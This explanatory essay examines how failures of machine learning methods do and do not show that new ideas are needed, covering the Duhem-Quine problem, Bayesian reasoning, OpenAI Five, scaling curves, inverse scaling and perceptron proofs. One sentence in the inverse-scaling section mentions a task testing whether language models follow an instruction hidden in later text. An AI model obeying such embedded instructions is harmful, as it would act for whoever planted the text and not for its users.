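# Testing machine learning methods to their limits, and what the limits say about the advances still needed

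## What a failure can and cannot show about a method

Machine learning programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers often take a method that works on some tasks and look for where it fails, using a very large training run, a harder version of a task, or a mathematical proof. They then diagnose the cause of the failure and use that diagnosis to argue for the new idea that the field needs. How much to trust such an argument depends mostly on how many other explanations of the failure have not been ruled out.

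### The basic terms

A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on the result. The strengths of the connections between units are the network's weights, which make up most of its parameters, the numbers that the training algorithm adjusts. The algorithm repeatedly computes the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and changes the parameters slightly to lower it. Researchers call this search for good parameter values optimisation.

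A language model is a neural network that learns from text. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, developers train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss for that token is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. Most leading models use the transformer design. Its attention mechanism computes how much the other positions in the text should contribute to the network's processing at each position.

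Developers then refine the pretrained model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) attributes many recent gains to models that learn to write a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning text that comes before the answer. Models with this extra training are usually called reasoning models. In the report's example, a riddle about coffee beans, a model that answered immediately gave "sugar cube", while a reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the lines of the riddle and chose the coffee bean.

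A benchmark is a standard test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists its four components: a problem that defines what the model must predict, a dataset with separate parts for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public ranking. MNIST, a benchmark from the 1990s, tests whether a model can identify the digit in a small grey image. Current methods get about 99.87% of the images right, so the scores no longer separate good systems from better ones, which is called saturation.

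A method is a model design together with its training objective, data and training procedure. Scale is the amount of computation, data and parameters it uses. A conceptual advance is a new idea about architecture, objective or learning procedure, rather than more of what researchers already use.

### From a failure to a missing idea

Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. Method M fails at task T.
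2. So M lacks some property that T requires.
3. So the field needs advance A, which would supply the property.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) gives a language model a document and a copy with some elements removed, and asks what is missing. Many models did badly, even though they had both versions in front of them. The paper proposes that the cause lies in the transformer's attention mechanism, which works on text that is present, while a gap contains no text. To test this, the researchers put a visible placeholder wherever they had removed something, and they count the outcome as initial evidence for their explanation. These results do not yet show that models need a new attention mechanism that can represent gaps. One existing reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did well on two of the three kinds of document, and *AbsenceBench* itself raises the possibility that more computation at the time of answering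 would help.

An apparent limit is a point where a method fails for reasons nobody yet knows. It becomes an established limit once someone shows that the method itself causes the failure, rather than the test, the prompt, the data or the amount of training.

### Six explanations of the same failure

At least six things can produce a failed test. They run here roughly from the cheapest to check to the most expensive.

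A failure may be an artefact of a faulty test. ImageNet, for years the central benchmark for recognising objects in pictures, gives each image a single label, although Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that around 20% of the images have several plausible labels. Its usual metric accepts an answer if the official label is among the model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka construct an example in which a picture of a dog in a street is labelled "miniature schnauzer". The guesses "standard schnauzer", "giant schnauzer", "mailbox", "street sign" and "Irish terrier" count as an error, while "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" count as correct.

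A model may also fail a test because of poor elicitation. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, sampling and fine-tuning that a tester uses to get a model to show what it can do. It matters because a model's performance (what it shows on one occasion) can differ from its competence (the ability it has). Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe an experiment by Hu and Frank on grammar. One version asked models in words which of two sentences was better English. The other compared the probabilities that the models gave to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Comparing probabilities often gave better results, presumably because it did not also require skill at judging sentences. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a claim about capability with no account of the elicitation is only a claim about one test configuration.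 Some papers do limit their claims to the conditions they tested. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a gap between what a simple classifier can read from a model's internal states and what the model puts into words, but leaves open what other prompts or training would bring out.

Too little training can look like inability. Millière and Rathkopf discuss small transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A network could already contain a general mechanism for the task but still do badly on unseen sums because memorised answers interfered, until further training removed them. Anyone who stopped training early would have recorded a failure and might have blamed the network's design.

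Too little data has the same effect. The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, for example, drew 160 submissions, which used methods ranging from conventional statistics to machine learning to predict how the lives of American 15-year-olds would turn out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a lay-off. Freiesleben and Zezulka think these results don't establish that life outcomes are unpredictable, as some researchers wondered, because the dataset had 12,942 features but only 4,242 families, and lacked some of what mattered. Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the children and their families. One child had earned better grades than predicted thanks to a strong network of people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded.

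A method may also fail because training did not find good parameter values, even though they exist. Theorems show that some kinds of network, if large enough, can approximate practically any function, but not that training will find the approximation. As *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) points out, a model's predictions depend on the data, the architecture and, unless there is evidence to the contrary, details of the algorithm and the starting values.

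When the objective is wrong, successful training produces something other than what the researchers wanted. For example, a language model trained to predict web text lowers its loss by repeating a common misconception wherever people commonly write it. Scaling up such a model makes it better at predicting the text, but may not make its statements any more accurate.

The last possible cause of a failure is the architecture. If no setting of the parameters makes the network compute the required function, more data and longer training won't help. The diagnosis in *AbsenceBench* is weaker, since it concerns something attention handles badly rather than something it can never do.

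Only a wrong architecture or a wrong objective clearly requires a conceptual advance. Better settings for the existing algorithm sometimes fix poor optimisation, but sometimes it requires a new learning procedure.

### The Duhem-Quine problem

Philosophers of science know this problem from physics. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist writing at the start of the twentieth century, observed that a hypothesis yields a prediction only together with assumptions about instruments, surrounding conditions and other theories. When the prediction fails, the experiment shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but, in Duhem's words, "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge, and it is now called the Duhem-Quine thesis.

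The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses two planets to illustrate that a failed prediction does not by itself show whether the theory or another assumption is wrong. Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune in 1846. They tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, by postulating a planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory, eventually explained the anomaly.

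A model test has the same structure. The prediction that a model will pass rests on six assumptions: the answer key is right, the prompt brings out the ability, there was enough training and data, the optimiser found good parameters, the objective rewards the ability, and the architecture can express it. If the model fails, logic alone shows only that at least one of these assumptions is false. Freiesleben and Zezulka express the same dependence as M(F) ∧ A → I, where measurements M on a set of models F support a substantial inference I only with additional assumptions A. Someone who blames the prompt may be right, like the astronomers who predicted Neptune, or wrong, like those who predicted Vulcan.

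Some verdicts are still better than others. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that defenders of the thesis show only that one can always save a hypothesis by blaming something else, not that doing so is always reasonable. A Quinean would reply that our standards of reasonableness are also open to revision. Laudan's point seems more useful for model tests. One can always blame the prompt, but this becomes a poor excuse after fifty careful prompts have failed.

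### An invented example with numbers

Probability theory gives a way to share out the blame. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a method lacks some essential idea and that it does not, so the prior probability of a missing idea is 0.5. If the idea is missing, failure is certain. If it is not, the model still fails with probability 0.6, for one of the more mundane reasons. The model fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an idea is missing is now

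(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

That is a modest gain for what may have been a striking demonstration, and it is limited by the 0.6. Suppose the 0.6 is the sum of 0.10 for a faulty test, 0.30 for poor elicitation, 0.15 for too little training or data and 0.05 for poor optimisation, and that no two of these ever occur together. The researcher corrects the answer key and tries much better prompts, and the model still fails. Then she trains it for longer on more data, and it fails again.

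| Mundane explanations still open | Probability of failure if no idea is missing | Probability that an idea is missing, given the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Test, elicitation, training or data, optimisation | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| Training or data, optimisation | 0.20 | 0.833 |
| Optimisation | 0.05 | 0.952 |

A sceptic who starts at 0.2 instead of 0.5 reaches only 0.29 after the first failure, but 0.83 after all the checks. If the model passes at any stage, the probability of a missing idea drops to zero, because the example assumes that failure is certain when an idea is missing. A pass in a real test doesn't rule out a missing idea, because a model can also pass by guessing or from memory.

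The same result follows from a general formula by Strevens, which Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, reproduces. Let h be the central hypothesis, here that the method lacks nothing essential, and a the auxiliary one, that everything else about the test is in order. If a failure d refutes only the two together, then

P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) P(h)].

With P(h) = 0.5 and P(a | h) = 0.4 this gives 0.375, which is 1 minus 0.625. The more confident we are in the auxiliaries, the more a failure counts against the method. Philosophers disagree about how much such calculations settle. In *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), Strevens argues that the older standard solution begs the question against those who think the problem has no solution, and he offers his own as a replacement.

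The invented example leaves out rival methods, which also affect how much a failure counts against a method. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, reconstructs a nineteenth-century case in which the moon's motion turned out to disagree with Newton's theory. He gives the theory a prior probability of 0.6, and gives 0.9 to the auxiliary assumption that nothing like tidal friction was disturbing the motion. After the disagreement, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the auxiliary falls to 0.067. The theory loses so little because hardly any rival could explain the observation either. Those that could account for only about 2% of the probability Dorling gives to all rivals. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is a task on which every method fails, including the proposed improvement. Such a result is little evidence against any one design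 and more reason to suspect something the methods share, as happened with the thin data of the Fragile Families Challenge. It is therefore worth running the improved method on the same test before blaming the old one.

### Enough, or the only way

If the diagnosis still holds and someone builds advance A, two claims can be made about A, and they need different evidence.

One is that A is sufficient to remove the failure. Researchers can test this fairly directly by running the method with and without A, holding the data, computation and test fixed, and seeing whether the failure goes away.

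The other claim is that A is necessary because nothing else would have removed the failure. "The field needs A" makes this claim, and a successful experiment with A is almost no evidence for it, since the experiment doesn't test the alternatives. Duhem had the same worry about physics. Even if an experiment refuted one of two theories of light, he asked, "shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

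Transformers that must answer immediately fail at many problems that take several steps, and prompting them to think step by step greatly improves the results. Written reasoning may help because it gives the model more computation before it answers, and there may be other ways to provide that, so these failures don't show that a model has to put its reasoning into words. Millière and Rathkopf describe a network by Geiping and colleagues that repeats an internal computation as often as the user allows and writes no intermediate text. One test item asked what was too big when someone making lamps out of glow sticks and jars "had to get larger jars". The network preferred "jars" after a few repetitions but switched to "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. The comparison with step-by-step prompting is loose because the two remedies come from different models and tests.

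Anyone who claims that an advance A is necessary must also rule out the possibility that the existing method would succeed at a larger scale. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, used an existing reinforcement learning method at very large scale. The strongest support for necessity would be a proof that no model of a certain class can do the task. Any solution must then lie outside that class, though A may be only one of many that would work.

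## Running an existing method at far larger scale

OpenAI began working on the video game Dota 2 because existing reinforcement learning algorithms seemed unable to master it, and the team hoped this would force them to build better tools. They expected to need a conceptual advance, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning. After their system, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions, OpenAI reported that the fundamental improvement the project had needed was scale.

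### Why Dota 2 seemed to need a new idea

In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, who gathers gold and fights. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times per game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) compares this with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. Each team sees only the part of the map near its own units, and a hero has between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions at a typical step.

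The length of the game looked like the worst of these problems because it makes credit assignment hard. If a bad decision in the 10th minute causes a team to lose in the 45th, the learning algorithm has to find that decision among thousands of others.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is meant to shorten the sequence of decisions. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) describes it as adding routines of many actions to the basic actions an agent can take. In the options framework, a popular version, each routine has its own rules for choosing basic actions and for stopping, and a controller only picks the next routine. If each routine lasted 200 steps, the controller would make 100 choices in a game of Dota 2 instead of 20,000.

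OpenAI Five had no such hierarchy. In June 2018, when the system was beating amateur teams, OpenAI wrote that researchers, including its own, had generally believed long time horizons would require fundamentally new advances and had not given existing algorithms enough credit.

### Proximal Policy Optimization and self-play

The algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), published in 2017. It trains a policy, a function that takes what the agent has observed so far and assigns a probability to each action. In OpenAI Five the policy was a neural network with about 159 million parameters and a memory that carried over from step to step. Five copies of it controlled the five heroes. Training repeats four steps:

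1. The current policy plays, drawing its actions at random according to their probabilities, and the system records what happens.
2. Another output of the same network, the value function, estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Comparing this estimate with the rewards that came, and with the estimate for later situations, gives each action an advantage A, which is positive if the action turned out better than expected.
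3. The algorithm changes the parameters to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.
4. The updated policy plays new games.

The recorded games are evidence about the policy that played them, so a large change in step 3 takes the new policy beyond what the data support. PPO removes the incentive for such changes. Let r be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The algorithm maximises the average of

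min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where clip replaces any r outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of 2. Raising its probability to 0.12 raises the expression from 2 to 2.4, but going on to 0.20 earns nothing more. If the advantage were −2, the algorithm would gain by lowering the probability to 0.08 and no further.

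The data also go out of date quickly. In smaller experiments, Berner and colleagues trained on games recorded about eight parameter versions earlier. This delay of a few minutes, in a project that lasted many months, slowed learning significantly.

In self-play, a policy trains against copies of itself. OpenAI Five started with random parameters and had no records of human games to imitate. Both sides wandered aimlessly at first, but they improved together, so the opponents stayed usefully difficult. Within several days, the policy had learned basic human strategies. It played its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%, because an agent trained only against its latest version may forget how to deal with other styles of play. Once the current policy had beaten an older version, the system chose that version less often.

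### How far ahead the system looked

The agent maximised a discounted sum of future rewards, in which a reward t steps away counts γ^t times its face value, for some γ just below 1. The half-life is the number of steps after which a reward counts half. Setting γ^n = 0.5 and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln γ.

At 7.5 observations per second of play, the two values that OpenAI reported in June 2018 work out as follows.

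| γ | Half-life in steps | Half-life in game time | Weight of a reward 20,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 346 | 46 seconds | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 0.9997 | 2,310 | 5 minutes 8 seconds | about 1/400 |

During training, the team gradually raised γ from the first value to the second. The longest half-life in the original PPO paper had been half a second. Later the team went further still. Berner and colleagues took a trained agent and continued its training with different horizons, and its win rate kept rising up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. (Their horizon is the length of a step divided by 1 − γ, which makes it about 1.44 times the half-life.)

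PPO could therefore learn over much longer time horizons than anyone had tried before. But the last column of the table shows that even with the higher γ, winning had hardly any weight at the start of a game. The agent needed rewards that came sooner, so its designers added them.

### The result, and how much of it was scale

OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, the annual Dota 2 championship, in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. By then it had used about 800 petaflop/s-days of computation (roughly 7 × 10²² operations) and played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 over ten months. OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times more training compute.

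A win over one team might have depended on surprise, so OpenAI then let the public play against the system for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Berner and colleagues count 3,140 abandoned games as wins, but without them the rate is still 99.0%.

A second training run shows that computation can't be the whole explanation for the improvement. While training OpenAI Five, the team changed the game, the system's inputs and its network more than twenty times without restarting. Afterwards they trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch under the final conditions. It used 150 petaflop/s-days and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. If that final system, from April, had used eight times as much computation as the one that lost in August, the August system had used about 100 petaflop/s-days. Rerun became far stronger with only half as much again. It also had a larger network,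 which is another form of scale. Its other advantages were months of bug fixes and better inputs and settings, which are neither scale nor a new learning algorithm.

Using the same architecture and algorithm, Rerun also surpassed the skill level at which the original agent had plateaued. The original agent probably plateaued because of the path its training had taken, but someone who had seen only that run could easily have mistaken the plateau for a limit of PPO.

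### How much help the designers gave

OpenAI Five's reward is the strongest reason to doubt that scale replaced hierarchical reinforcement learning. The system earned points for winning, but also for gaining gold and experience, damaging towers and keeping its heroes alive. People who knew the game chose these rewards. They broke a long game into shorter-term goals, which is part of what a hierarchy of routines is supposed to do.

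OpenAI tested twice whether the intermediate rewards were necessary. In an earlier one-on-one version, an agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly and reached the level of semi-professionals, some way below OpenAI's best agent. Berner and colleagues then ran a small experiment of the same kind in the full game. On their rating scale, random play scores 0, a hand-written program scores about 105, and the version that beat OG scores 254. The agent rewarded only for the result reached 155, enough to beat the program consistently, but nobody ran it at full scale, so we don't know whether it would have reached championship level. So the intermediate rewards were not necessary for learning to coordinate over long games, but they may have been necessary for winning the championship at a price OpenAI could pay.

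The designers helped the system in other ways too. Fixed scripts chose which items to buy and which abilities to improve, and controlled the courier that carries items to the heroes. Berner and colleagues believe that the agent would eventually have done better without the scripts, but they stopped replacing them once it was good enough to beat the best humans. The system also read about 16,000 numbers describing the state of the game directly from the software at every step, so it didn't have to interpret images or click around for information as a human must. These aids make it less clear that the system mastered the whole game, but they matter less to the question about long horizons, since the policy still had to decide where to move and when to fight.

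The restriction on heroes is harder to judge. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. The team spent several weeks training with up to 25, and that system reached roughly the 95th percentile of players but was improving too slowly to reach professional level in time. Berner and colleagues are more optimistic than this result suggests, because a small experiment with 80 heroes learned only about 20% more slowly than one with 17. But that experiment covered only early training, and the slow improvement with 25 heroes appeared at a much higher level of skill.

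It is unclear whether OpenAI Five's network developed something like a hierarchy by itself. Raiman and colleagues trained small additional networks to predict later events from its internal memory. In the first game against OG, these networks predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. Raiman and colleagues take such predictions, made 30 to 90 seconds ahead, as evidence of planning. I think they show only that the memory contained information about what the team was likely to do, some of which might follow from the position of the game.

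The project did not reduce the amount of experience needed for learning. The agent trained on 45,000 years of play, far more than people need to become professionals and more than a machine can get outside a simulator. PPO also worked poorly when data was reused. Using each piece of data two or three times, instead of about once, could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from learning a competent policy at all. OpenAI named reducing the amount of experience as a next challenge for reinforcement learning. The project's success showed that OpenAI had been wrong to think the game required hierarchical methods, but they might still help with this challenge, since one of their purposes is to learn from less data.

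### Reading a limit from a curve

Few teams can spend ten months finding out whether a failure disappears with scale. The usual alternative is to train several smaller models, fit a curve to their results and extend it. For language models, the loss typically follows a power law plus a constant:

L(C) = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α.

C is the training compute, and L∞, C₀ and α are numbers fitted to the data. As compute grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving L∞, the irreducible term. Some of L∞ comes from the text itself, because nobody can predict with certainty the next word of a sentence that could continue in several ways. But a fit to one family of models cannot separate this unpredictability from patterns that the family is unable to learn, so L∞ is not necessarily a limit for every method.

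The constant is also difficult to measure. In the following invented example, one curve has a floor at 1.5 and the other has none.

| Compute (smallest run = 1) | 1.5 + C^(−0.1) | 2.5 × C^(−0.0347) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 2.29 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.75 | 1.55 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.63 | 1.22 |

A researcher whose largest run is 100 could not tell the curves apart if the measurements were at all noisy, even though only one of them implies a limit.

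Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because scores in games need not rise smoothly. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of StarPilot, a shooting game in which the agent earns 1 point per enemy and 10 for reaching the end. Getting to an average of 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but getting from there to 15 or 20 takes little more. A flat stretch in the score can therefore reflect how the game awards points. They replaced the score with "intrinsic performance" I, the least compute with which any model in the family reaches that score. It then followed

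I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E),

where N is the number of parameters, E is the amount of interaction with the game, and the other symbols are fitted constants. If E grows while N stays fixed, the second term vanishes and the first does not. The agent stops improving, although a larger network trained in the same way would continue.

The law held in several games, including a one-against-one version of Dota 2. Hilton and colleagues also varied the horizon in a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. A longer horizon mostly changed the coefficient, not the exponent, in the relation between compute and the best model size. If real games behave similarly, a longer horizon multiplies the compute needed for training by some factor but doesn't create a point where scale stops helping. That fits what happened with OpenAI Five, though a digit-labelling task is weak evidence of how real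 games behave.

### A ceiling that moved

Language models now go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The natural measure is the pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct, and this can't exceed 1. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

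R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, a model has made 90% of its total gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times, so more of the same training adds very little after that.

The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. In their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) and extended it to 100,000. The model's results stayed close to the prediction. Three repeated runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so larger differences between recipes are probably not due to chance.

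Some of the differences were much larger. One recipe's fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer. The software that generated answers and the software that updated the model had been computing slightly different probabilities for the same words, and the ratio r in PPO-style training is very sensitive to such discrepancies. Numerical error had therefore lowered the ceiling below what reinforcement learning could reach on these problems. But the size of the effect depended on the rest of the recipe. Leaving the extra precision out of the final recipe, which combined several improvements, made little difference to the same model.

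Longer answers and larger batches of training problems also raised the ceiling, but both slowed progress at first, so they would have been rejected after a short comparison. A larger model raised performance further, surpassing the smaller one with a sixth of the compute for reinforcement learning. The ceiling, A, is therefore a property of a particular model and recipe. A researcher can use it to decide when to stop scaling that combination, but not to determine whether improvement requires a new idea, a larger model or a corrected setting.

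Most experiments may also stop too early to reach a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau typically appears only late, beyond the reach of most training runs with limited compute. It compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which the pass rate rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor. Both fitted the observed results almost perfectly, and their predictions were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. The simpler law must eventually fail because a pass rate can't exceed 1, but a good fit to the early part of a run doesn't show where.

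Even a correctly predicted ceiling applies only to problems like those in training. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with small batches stopped improving on separate benchmarks while still improving on the held-out problems. Neither curve shows whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

A failure that gets worse with scale seems to be much better evidence of a missing idea than one that stays the same. In inverse scaling, performance on a task falls as models get larger or train for longer. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find examples, with a top prize of $100,000. They awarded eleven third prizes among the 99 submissions, but none met the criteria for a first or second prize. They tested models trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³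 operations. On every winning task, people agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time, so wrong answer keys do not explain the results.

McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes:

| Proposed cause | A winning task |
|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instructions | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake |
| The model imitates bad reasoning in its training text | Infer from "if P then Q" and "not Q" that P is false |
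| An easier task distracts from the real one | Answer a question to which someone has added "not" |
| Correct examples in the prompt suggest a wrong rule | Judge whether a bet was worth taking, after examples in which every good bet happened to win |

In the last of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was good. The right answer depends on the bet's expected value, the average result if one could take it many times. In the examples, bets with a positive expected value win and bets with a negative one lose, so judging by the outcome also gives the right answer. In the final question, it gives the wrong one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models generally started near chance and dropped below it at around 10²² operations. A model that understood nothing would guess and score near chance, so these models had apparently picked up a rule from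 the examples and were consistently applying the wrong one.

Extending the curves suggested that larger models would do even worse, and that developers would have to change the training objective or the data. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested that prediction with Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used five times the training compute of any model in the original evaluation. Only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. Average performance across ten of the tasks fell and then rose again as the models grew.

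Wei and colleagues attribute the U shape to distracting tasks that only large enough models can avoid. With the negated questions, for example, a small model would guess, a medium-sized one would ignore the "not", and a large one would account for it. The decline would then be a sign of partial ability. Extrapolating the trend, which had been measured over five orders of magnitude, would still have predicted the wrong direction for the change that came within the next factor of five.

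PaLM differed from the earlier models in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that comparing model families by compute can mislead. Performance on four tasks also kept getting worse, and improving it might take more scale or a different training objective. On another task, which tested whether models would follow an instruction hidden in later text, performance at first improved with scale and then declined. I think these results are a good reason to distrust extrapolation, whether performance is improving or worsening, but not a reason to expect more scale to fix every such failure.

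A more recent case in which larger models did worse has a simpler explanation. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that models with at most 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion on 115 of 1,485 problems. The small models averaged 66.1% on those problems and the large ones 41.5%. Selecting problems on which small models did better inflates that gap. More importantly, requiring short answers reversed the ranking, which suggests that the larger models did worse because of how they were prompted, not because they had lost an ability.

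### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning models can also be scaled by lengthening their chain of thought, but this does not always help. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high as models reasoned for longer, so it introduced five main tasks to look for conditions under which accuracy would fall, and found some. On the tasks from the earlier contest, where larger models had done worse, accuracy declined little with longer reasoning. The two kinds of inverse scaling therefore seem to have different causes, and fixing one may not help with the other.

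*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that additional reasoning can worsen answers to questions that depend mainly on factual knowledge. This is perhaps because a model can work out a sum by thinking for longer but may have no way to work out a fact it never learned. Access to a reference work would be a more obvious remedy than a new architecture.

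In at least one case, the training reward kept longer reasoning from improving accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. Without reasoning training, performance collapsed as the chain of thought grew longer, and after standard reinforcement learning it fluctuated with no clear benefit. When training rewarded the quality of the reasoning process, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to a peak of 76.5%. With an added penalty for overthinking, it reached 77.1% with chains of only about 35 to 40 tokens.

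## Mathematical proofs of what a method cannot do

Unlike experiments, a mathematical proof can show that a method would still fail at sizes nobody has tried, because it covers every setting of the parameters and often every size. But a proof applies only to a precisely defined class of machines, and the methods people use, or could easily switch to, may fall outside that class.

### A threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or

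The best-known example concerns the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. Its basic part is the threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt's group had a simple rule for adjusting the weights after each mistake, and a theorem guaranteed that the rule would eventually find correct weights if any existed.

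For some tasks, none exist. Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are w₁ and w₂, a threshold unit must satisfy four inequalities:

| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. Therefore, no amount of data or training can produce weights and a threshold that meet all the conditions.

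Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes a network that solves the problem by adding one hidden unit between the inputs and the output. The hidden unit receives each input with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. The output unit receives each input with weight 1 and the hidden unit with weight −2, and has a threshold of 0.5. With one input on, the output unit's sum is 1, so it switches on. With both on, its sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off.

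### Parity and connectedness

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, studied a more powerful machine than a single threshold unit. It looks at a grid of black and white points through a set of yes-or-no tests, which they call partial predicates. If φ(X) is 1 when figure X passes a test and 0 otherwise, the machine answers yes when

Σ α_φ φ(X) > θ.

Training can change only the weights α and the threshold. If a test may examine two points together, exclusive-or is easy. With no restriction on the tests, the machine could compute any function, because one of the tests could be that function. Minsky and Papert therefore limited what each test could examine. The order of a machine is the largest number of points that any of its tests examines.

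Order does not always match what seems difficult to people. Convexity needs only order 3, since a figure is convex unless it contains two points with a missing point on the line between them, and a separate test can check each such triplet. Parity, the question of whether the number of black points is odd, needs order n on a grid of n points. At least one test has to examine the entire grid. The proof supposes that a machine of order k computes parity, and then derives a lower limit on k:

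1. Parity depends only on how many points are black. One can therefore rearrange the points in every possible way, average the weights over all the rearrangements, and still have a machine that answers correctly.
2. Any test on at most k points equals a weighted sum of tests that ask "are all of these points black?", each about at most k points. After the averaging, all such tests on j points have the same weight, β_j.
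3. A figure with m black points passes C(m, j) of the tests on j points, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from m. The machine's total is the sum of β_j C(m, j) for j from 0 to k, which is a polynomial in m of degree at most k.
4. This total has to be above θ when m is odd and not above it when m is even, so it crosses θ n times between m = 0 and m = n. A polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times. So k is at least n.

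For n = 2, this is the exclusive-or result again.

Machines whose tests each cover only a small area cannot determine whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. Minsky and Papert prove this with four figures. One set that works has three long parallel lines, one above another, with a short stroke at each end joining the middle line to either the top or the bottom line. If both strokes go up, the bottom line is separate, and if both go down, the top line is. The figure is connected only if one stroke goes up and the other goes down.

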